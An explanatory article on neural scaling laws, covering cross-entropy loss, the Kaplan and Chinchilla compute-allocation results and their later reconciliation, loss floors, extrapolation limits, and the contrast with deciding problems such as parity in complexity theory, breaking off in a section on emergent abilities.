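# Neural scaling laws and the formal limits of computation: what loss curves measure and what models can decide

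## What loss measures and what it means to decide a problem

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a given text. Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to measurements, that relate a model's average prediction error to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computation used in training. Computability theory and complexity theory, two branches of theoretical computer science, study which problems a given kind of machine can answer correctly on every input and how many steps it needs. Arguments about the prospects of AI draw on both scaling research and theoretical computer science, but the word "scale" means something different in the two fields.

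### Tokens, parameters, data and compute

A language model works on tokens, which Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, describe as the basic units of text (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model receives it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a corpus of web pages that averaged 1.4 tokens per word.

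A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Training goes through a large corpus, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to give such tokens more probability. Researchers measure training data in tokens and training compute in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. Kaplan and colleagues estimate six operations per parameter for each training token, two to compute the prediction and four to work backward to how each parameter should change.

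*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Chinchilla has fewer parameters than GPT-3 but used more training data and compute, so "a bigger model" is ambiguous unless the quantity is specified.

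This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training is any training that follows, such as fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pre-training gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes post-training as drawing out abilities already latent in the base model, though it acknowledges that newer methods make the boundary between the phases less clear. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pre-training.

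### Cross-entropy loss, worked through

The prediction error in a scaling law is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token after reading the first, and so on. Suppose that the text is "Rain fell all night", that each word is one token, and that a model produced these (invented) probabilities:

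| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Rain | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Rain | fell | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Rain fell | all | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Rain fell all | night | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 9.21, and the loss is a quarter of that, 2.30 nats. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the loss to 3.32 bits.

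Only the probability of the token that came next enters the sum. The model may have given "Snow" a higher probability than "Rain", but that affects the loss only because probability spent on "Snow" was not available for "Rain". Doubling any one of the four probabilities lowers the loss by the same 0.17, whether "Rain" goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or "night" goes from 0.5 to 1. A model can therefore improve its loss while its most likely token at every position stays the same. The loss rises sharply when the model gives the correct token a very low probability. If it had given "night" one chance in a million, that token alone would have added 13.8 to the sum.

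Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and here it is exactly 10. The four probabilities multiply to 0.0001, and the fourth root of 1/0.0001 is 10, so on average the model did as well as if it had faced ten equally likely tokens at each step. Raschka treats that reading only as an intuition, and in this example the inverse probabilities vary widely, from 2 for "night" to 100 for "Rain". A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. For the 50,257-token vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues, that means a loss of 10.8. Some papers and companies report cross-entropy loss as "log-perplexity".

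Losses can be compared directly only when they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. Zhong and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 925 stories from Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token. OpenAI reports about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code. These losses correspond to perplexities of 12.9 and 2.5, but they don't show how much better GPT-4 predicts text, because one was measured on fiction and the other on code, and the two tokenizers split text differently. When only the tokenizers differ, Raschka suggests dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens.

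### The loss floor

No model can get its average loss below the entropy of the source, which is the uncertainty that remains even when the true probabilities are known. For a text that records the flips of a fair coin, the best possible predictor gives heads and tails 0.5 each and has an average loss of 0.69 nats per flip, equal to the entropy. A model that always gives heads 0.9 averages 1.20. For any source, the average loss equals the entropy plus a penalty for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so the average loss is always an upper bound on the entropy.

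Shannon estimated the floor for English long before these models existed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess a passage letter by letter, counting spaces as letters. In one passage of 129 characters, the subject guessed 89 correctly on the first try. When the subject knew the preceding hundred letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time. Shannon used such counts to derive bounds on the entropy, and put ordinary literary English at around one bit per letter, compared with 4.76 bits for a random pick among 26 letters and a space. The figure Zhong and colleagues obtained from Llama agrees fairly well with this. Their 2.56 nats per token is 3.7 bits, and a token covers three or four characters, which gives roughly one bit per character.

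The agreement does not settle where the floor is. Shannon's results seemed to level off at about a hundred letters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with four language models and contexts of up to roughly 10,000 characters. On general web text the loss per character kept falling slowly over the whole range, whereas on poems it appeared to flatten. The web-text curves are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks to zero as the context grows, though a slow decline over a finite range is weak evidence for that. A safer conclusion is that the floor depends on the kind of text and the amount of preceding context, so there is no single "entropy of English".

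Attempts to estimate the floor from training runs have not done better. Kaplan and colleagues guessed about 1.7 nats per token, based on where two of their fitted curves would cross, and called the numbers behind the guess highly uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues included the floor as a separate constant in their fitted formula. OpenAI, which had far larger models to work with, wrote in 2026 that it does not know the inherent entropy of its evaluation data. The significance of a small gain depends on the floor, since a drop in loss from 0.80 to 0.78 removes 2.5% of the reducible loss if the floor is zero and 40% if it is 0.75.

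A model can reach a training loss below the entropy of the source by memorising its training text, but it learns nothing general by doing so. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) estimated the entropy token by token and found that models which approached these estimates in training without going below them did better on new text than models trained without regard to entropy. For this reason, a useful loss figure comes from held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

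### Problems, algorithms and deciding

A loss is an average over the text in the evaluators' sample. The theory of computation sets a stricter standard because its basic object is the decision problem, a yes-or-no question about each of infinitely many inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* identifies such a problem with the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. For instance, the problem of telling whether a number is prime is the set of prime numbers.

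Parity is the simpler problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives language models this problem in a plainly worded prompt. One instance is the string 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0, which has five 1s, so the answer is yes, written as the digit 1.

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that someone or something can carry out mechanically. One algorithm for parity keeps a single bit of memory, starts it at 0, reads the string from left to right, and flips the bit at every 1. On the string above, the bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the last value is the answer. The textbook chapter *Loops and infinity* quotes a remark attributed to the logician Stephen Kleene that an algorithm is "a finite answer to an infinite number of questions". The parity algorithm fits this description well because its few instructions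 work for strings of every length.

An algorithm decides a problem if it gives the correct yes or no answer on every input after finitely many steps. If it errs or runs forever on even one input, however rare, it does not decide the problem. For example, a table listing the parity of every string of up to 20 bits is correct on more than two million inputs, but it does not decide parity because it has no entries for longer strings. Circuits with fixed wiring have the same limitation. *Loops and infinity* shows a circuit that computes the parity of five bits using four copies of a two-bit component, and it accepts only five-bit inputs.

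Parity is also a favourite test because flipping any one bit reverses the answer. Someone who has seen 999 bits of a 1,000-bit string knows nothing about its parity unless the last bit is known to be more likely one value than the other. A rough count of the 1s is useless, and no shortcut works for typical strings. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes it as surprisingly unclear under which conditions transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, can or cannot solve such an elementary task.

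Complexity theorists study how much time and memory an algorithm needs to decide a problem, as a function of the input length, n. By convention, they measure time in the worst case, as the largest number of steps the algorithm needs on any input of that length, and they ignore constant factors to focus on how that number grows. The parity procedure takes about n steps, so doubling the length of the string roughly doubles the number of steps, while the memory stays at one bit.

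For problems about numbers, n is the count of digits, not the number itself. The simplest way to find a factor of a number is to try dividing it by every smaller one. The steps grow in proportion to the number being factored, so each extra binary digit doubles them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a numeral of 60 binary digits can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Testing whether two numbers share a factor takes far fewer steps, because Euclid's algorithm needs a number of divisions proportional only to the number of digits. Theorists usually consider a problem feasible if the steps grow like a power of n, and traditionally consider it infeasible if they grow like 2ⁿ.

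### Two meanings of scale

A simple convention lets us treat a next-token predictor as a machine that decides problems. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) have the network read a string and output one probability, and they count the string as accepted if the probability is at least one half. One can then ask which problems the trained network decides. They stress that the length of the input is not a parameter of the network, so in the theory one transformer takes strings of any length, as any algorithm would. Real models have a context window, the maximum number of tokens they can read at once, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example.

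In the scaling-law literature, "scale" means parameters, training data or training compute, all of which the developers choose before anyone uses the model. In complexity theory, the quantity that grows is n, the length of the input, and whoever poses the question chooses it. A company can multiply a model's parameters by ten without changing n, and a user can send the same model 100 bits and then 100,000. The notation can also be confusing, because Kaplan and colleagues use capital N for the number of parameters and Scheibner and colleagues use it for the number of characters of context.

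Kaplan and colleagues measured loss but left open whether reducing it further would improve performance on tasks that people care about. Raschka cautions that perplexity does not directly measure factual accuracy or reasoning, since a model can give high probability to common patterns of text and still answer wrongly. A model with more parameters, data and compute might well answer parity correctly on longer strings than its predecessor did, as a longer lookup table would. A separate question is whether more scale, of any kind, also enlarges the set of problems that a model decides.

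## The power laws of 2020 and their correction

Error rates were known to fall smoothly with more training data long before large language models existed. In 2001 Banko and Brill found that error in choosing the right word from a set that writers often confuse fell as a power of the amount of training text. By 2017 Hestness and colleagues had found similar curves in translation, speech recognition and image processing. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, recounts this history. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues extended the measurements to much larger language models and used them to recommend how to allocate training compute. Two years later another team showed that the advice was wrong, but no one explained why until 2024.

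### The 2020 experiments

The training text was WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As a rough test of quality, the team kept only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of user approval. The collection contained 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, of which the team held back 660 million for testing. They also measured loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

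Almost all the models were transformers that read 1,024 tokens at a time. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, and the training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the whole corpus. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, using a batch of about 524,000 tokens each time. This came to 131 billion tokens, or between five and six passes through the full corpus.

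The parameter counts leave out the embeddings, a table that converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the table because the results then fell on a cleaner curve. With parameters counted this way, the shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters. The type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a text but did worse on later ones.

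### Three curves with small exponents

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one such curve for each kind of scale, with the other two large enough not to limit the model's performance. The table below gives their formulas, and its last two columns follow from the exponents.

| Quantity scaled | Fitted loss (nats per token) | Ten times as much lowers loss by | Halving the loss takes |
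|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% | 9,000 times as many |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times as many |
| Training compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as much |

Compute is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The compute figures are partly estimates, because large batches waste some compute and the team calculated how much each run would have used with smaller ones. Without that adjustment, the exponent is 0.057.

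The formula for N gives a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.93 with ten times as many, and 1.62 with a hundred times as many. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 16%, so the reduction shrinks from 0.37 to 0.31 nats. To halve the loss, compute must grow by a factor k that satisfies k^0.05 = 2, so k is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The large constants inside the brackets change with the tokenizer and the vocabulary, so they have no fundamental meaning.

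*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, restates the exponents as the resources needed to reach a given accuracy. If accuracy means 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th power and the parameters as the 13th. This is easy to miss in the 2020 paper's plots because both axes are logarithmic and the vertical axis covers a far smaller range than the horizontal one. In the compute plot, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. The essay also estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the training compute of its predecessor. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by 19%.

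Ord accepts that the curves are smooth and long-lasting, and calls them evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Developers had good reason to value the predictability, because in 2020 they could still multiply their spending many times over and use a smooth curve to estimate the loss they would get for it. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of about 3 each year according to an estimate the essay cites. In Ord's account, however, these improvements change only the constant, not the exponent.

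### Dividing a compute budget

A developer rarely scales one quantity alone. For N and D together, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

If D is very large, the second term vanishes and the formula becomes a power law in N. If N is very large, it becomes a power law in D. The formula fitted well except for the smallest training sets, of about 20 million tokens. It also implies that the amount of text a model needs to avoid overfitting, or memorising its training text, grows as N^0.74, so a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times as much text.

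Avoiding overfitting is a different aim from getting the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Since compute is roughly 6ND, a fixed budget can pay for a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. To find the best split, the team fitted another formula, a sum of two terms:

L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of parameter updates, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. For a fixed amount of compute, the sum is smallest when training stops at a loss about 10% above its final level. Researchers usually trained much closer to the final level. Compared with stopping at 2% above it, stopping at 10% reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute.

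Along this optimal path, N grew as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues could not all hold indefinitely, because data that grows as C^0.27 eventually falls behind what a growing model needs to avoid overfitting. They placed this conflict near 10⁴ petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and used that point to guess the loss floor. They described the conflict as many orders of magnitude away, but 10⁴ petaflop-days is 8.6 × 10²³ operations, only about one and a half times what Chinchilla's training used two years later.

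In the paper's discussion section, Kaplan and colleagues also warned against reading the curves as a measure of ability. "Smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements", they wrote. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it. They did not test this point experimentally, but it is plausible because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a model that acquires it raises the probability of those tokens from 0.01 to 0.99. The loss on each of them falls by 4.6 nats, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005, which is much smaller than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between runs differing only in their random starting point.

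### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann and colleagues, at the company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their largest was ten times the size of Kaplan's largest. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths and smoothed the loss curves. At each of 1,500 levels of compute they then looked up which size had the lowest loss.
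- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and fitted a parabola through the losses to locate the best size.
- **A formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all these runs.

The optimal parameter count N grew with compute C as C^0.50 when estimated from the training curves, C^0.49 from the fixed budgets and C^0.46 from the formula. Kaplan's exponent was 0.73. With an exponent of 0.5, parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should multiply both by about 3.2.

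The equation is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Substituting C/(6N) for D makes the loss depend on N alone for a given C. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, the point at which a small proportional increase in parameters would reduce the loss as much as the same proportional increase in text. Solving for N shows that the best N grows as C to the power β/(α + β), which is where the 0.46 comes from.

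The training-curve method and the fixed-budget method both put the best ratio near 20 training tokens per parameter. By the training-curve estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and one the size of GPT-3 needs 3.7 trillion, about twelve times what GPT-3 had. The largest model in the comparison, MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on only half a token per parameter.

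To test the prediction, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
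| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, harder reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in 2 and worse in 4. The gap in perplexity is only 0.08 nats. Even that may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, since a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to the other tests. They also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and made small changes to the tokenizer and the mix of training text. Most importantly, they had only two comparable runs of this size. The comparison supports using more text per parameter, but it cannot establish the best ratio.

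A smaller experiment, with a training budget of 10²¹ operations, gave a cleaner comparison. Kaplan's rule predicted an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the new rule predicted about 2.9 billion. The team trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the ratio of 20 minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Small models cost less to run, so many developers train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

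### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually during a warm-up and then let it decay toward zero. Kaplan's team used a single schedule, planned for 131 billion tokens. For smaller amounts of data, they read the loss partway through a run, when the learning rate had barely begun to decay. A model whose schedule ended at that point would have reached a lower loss, so the method understates what models can do with less data. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that it accounts for little of the disagreement.

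Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to the embeddings, which Kaplan's team left out of its parameter counts. One of the team's small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters by that count. Its embedding table, with 128 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, adds another 6.4 million. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the count is 1.5 billion and the table adds only 80 million, about 5%. The table grows in proportion to the width, while the rest of the network grows at least with the square of the width. So when the full size of a small model doubles, the counted size much more than doubles, and parameters seem to grow faster with compute than they really do.

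Pearce and Song first tested the idea by simulation. They used Hoffmann's equation to generate artificial loss curves for 20 model sizes spanning Kaplan's range, counted parameters as Kaplan's team had, and fitted the best size against compute. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants they used in the equation. They then trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the decay schedule moved the first exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49, as long as the learning rate was tuned.

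Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs. They began with a close copy of Kaplan's set-up and corrected one choice at a time. Each row below keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate. The figures are for RefinedWeb, a corpus of web pages.

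| Set-up | Exponent of the best N with C | Best tokens per parameter over the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Compute of the final layer included | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up scaled to model size | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan's compute estimates left out the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary and is as large as the embedding table. This understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. For small models, the best total amount of training was close to or below that, so they had to train on more text than they otherwise needed to finish the warm-up. The batches were also so large that small models got only a few hundred updates.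 All three problems affected small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

After all their corrections, Porian and colleagues predicted that the best model size for Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of its actual 70 billion parameters. So Hoffmann and colleagues were right about how to divide compute between model size and training data, but mostly wrong about why their results disagreed with the 2020 results. Learning-rate decay still lowers the loss considerably, including at larger compute budgets.

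Both explanations hold up, although they start from different exponents. Kaplan's 2020 paper reports 0.88 before adjusting for batch size and 0.73 after. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73, while Porian and colleagues start near the 0.88. When Porian's group tuned the optimiser but kept Kaplan's warm-up and compute count, they got 0.72. Their compute budgets were about as large as Kaplan's and much smaller than Hoffmann's, and they note that all three problems shrink as models grow.

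### A refit and a higher floor

Hoffmann's equation had a problem of its own. Its published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although the other two methods gave 20 and the team had used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They then fitted the same equation:

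| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E, the floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent of the best N with C | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

One clue was that Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for their exponent, which would have required some 600,000 training runs instead of a few hundred. Members of the original team confirmed that their fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which made the published fit worse. After the refit, all three methods agree.

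By the refitted equation, Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from its larger training set. Limited parameters add 0.05 nats to Gopher's loss and limited text adds 0.13, while for Chinchilla each adds 0.08. Chinchilla's smaller size therefore raised its loss by 0.03 nats relative to Gopher's, and its additional text lowered it by about 0.06.

The constants matter more for estimating how much loss remains. For Chinchilla, the original constants give a total loss of 1.92, 0.23 above their floor, and the refit gives 1.97, 0.16 above its own floor. The totals differ by less than 3%, but the original constants leave almost 50% more loss for future models to remove.

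A floor also changes the meaning of Ord's millionfold figure, which assumes that the loss can fall to zero. Pearce and Song calculate that the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.155 with the original constants and as C^−0.178 with the refitted ones, so halving that part of the loss takes about 90 or 50 times the compute, respectively. Halving the total loss from 3 to 1.5 is impossible with any amount of compute if the floor is 1.8. Forethought's essay notes that Chinchilla's loss curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes and treats the bend as worse scaling than Kaplan's. That is correct for the total loss, and any floor produces such a bend. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could greatly improve quality.

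Kaplan and colleagues left a floor out of their formulas because they saw no bend in their loss curves. To explain why, Pearce and Song fitted a curve without a floor to data generated from Hoffmann's equation for small models, with parameters counted in Kaplan's way. The curve fitted well, with an exponent between 0.066 and 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057. Over that range of sizes, a curve with a floor is hard to tell from one without.

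### How far the curves extrapolate

Developers fit scaling laws mainly to predict the results of training runs they have not yet done. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fitted law can cover. Of the 51 papers they surveyed, only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Most papers that gave the number of data points per curve used fewer than 50, and only 28 papers described how they fitted the curve. This makes it hard to tell a real difference between two laws from a difference in method.

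Omitting the floor causes large errors in extrapolation. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to five small models from Pythia, a public family of language models, and predicted the loss of larger ones on LAMBADA. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Including a floor cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6%. For a version of the family trained on text without duplicates, the average error with a floor was 10%.

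The choice of runs matters as much as the formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in those runs and Kaplan's 50%. This helps explain how a law can fit its own data very well and still lead to a poor choice of ratio. In *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann's formula had about three times as much error far outside the fitted range as within it, and the error rose about fourfold again when the fit used only a sparse selection of the runs. A new formula that keeps Hoffmann's exponents but lets N and D interact, as they do in Kaplan's, did much better on the sparse selection, so the form of the equation is still unsettled.

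Other results from 2026 are more encouraging about extrapolating over modest distances. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. With Kaplan's exponent, lowering the loss by 8% takes five times the compute. The prediction is good enough to plan a budget but too rough to choose between two similar designs.

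Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined why scaling laws from small models have a poor reputation. They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. The quality of the law depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune because a smaller share of combinations works well for them. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

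Lourie and colleagues found that different ways of counting parameters made little difference, in that each count yielded a reasonable curve. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's finding, because a count can yield an excellent curve and still lead to the wrong split of a compute budget, as Kaplan's did.

Even the well-tuned laws held up over only about one order of magnitude. When the team fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because each sample gave a very different estimate of the floor. More tuning cannot fully solve this, because small models' losses are far above the floor and contain little information about it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's error bars in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the data. These error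 bars also assume that the larger run follows the same curve, but a change in the optimiser or the training text can change the curve.

### Laws for a given recipe

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without regard to most details of its molecules. But they acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the formulas, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Theorists have since derived similar curves in simplified settings, but developers still obtain the constants by fitting.

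The regularity has held up across different datasets and research groups. Kaplan's exponent for N was nearly the same when the team tested its models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. Hoffmann's fixed-budget method gave 0.50 on a second corpus of web text and 0.53 on computer code. Porian's group, using different software and data, got 0.50 and 0.52. Engineering gains rarely follow one curve so steadily over many orders of magnitude.

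The exponents nevertheless depend on the conditions under which they were measured. The most direct evidence is the step-by-step table from Porian and colleagues, in which changing only the accounting and the training recipe, with the same architecture and text, lowered the exponent from 0.84 to 0.50. The exponent also depends on architecture. The same paper cites a study that found an exponent of 0.35 for simpler networks without the transformer's attention mechanism, which means that their data should grow much faster than their size. The effect of the training text is less clear. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek suggesting that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Porian's group studied one of the same corpora, got a result closer to Hoffmann's, and suspected that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text.

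A scaling law is an empirical regularity for one mix of data, one architecture and one training recipe, and developers have to measure it again if they change any of these. According to Lourie and colleagues, two models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they learned from the same text, but not necessarily if the text differs.

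## From lower loss to better performance on tasks

Developers pay for lower loss because they expect better performance on tasks such as answering exam questions, adding numbers or writing code. Base models tend to improve at such tasks as their loss falls, but the size and timing of the gains differ from task to task. In 2022 and 2023 researchers disagreed about whether some abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. Later studies compared thousands of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and found that the link between loss and task performance depends most on the training text.

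### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected cases from earlier evaluations, many of which used few-shot prompting, where the input contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model answers without further training. On an emergent task, the score stays near random guessing as models grow and then climbs well above it.

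Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases of sudden improvement with scale. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

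A flat performance curve can be misleading. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

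Wei and colleagues also applied the idea to training and prompting methods. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 10²³ operations. But another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different type, and Wei and colleagues stressed that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. With better training text, it might appear in a smaller model. Their main conclusion was that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from small models, so further scaling might bring other unexpected ones.

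### The scoring critique

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that the sharp jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A test that gives credit only for completely correct answers can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. The same models show steady gains when the score varies continuously with output quality.

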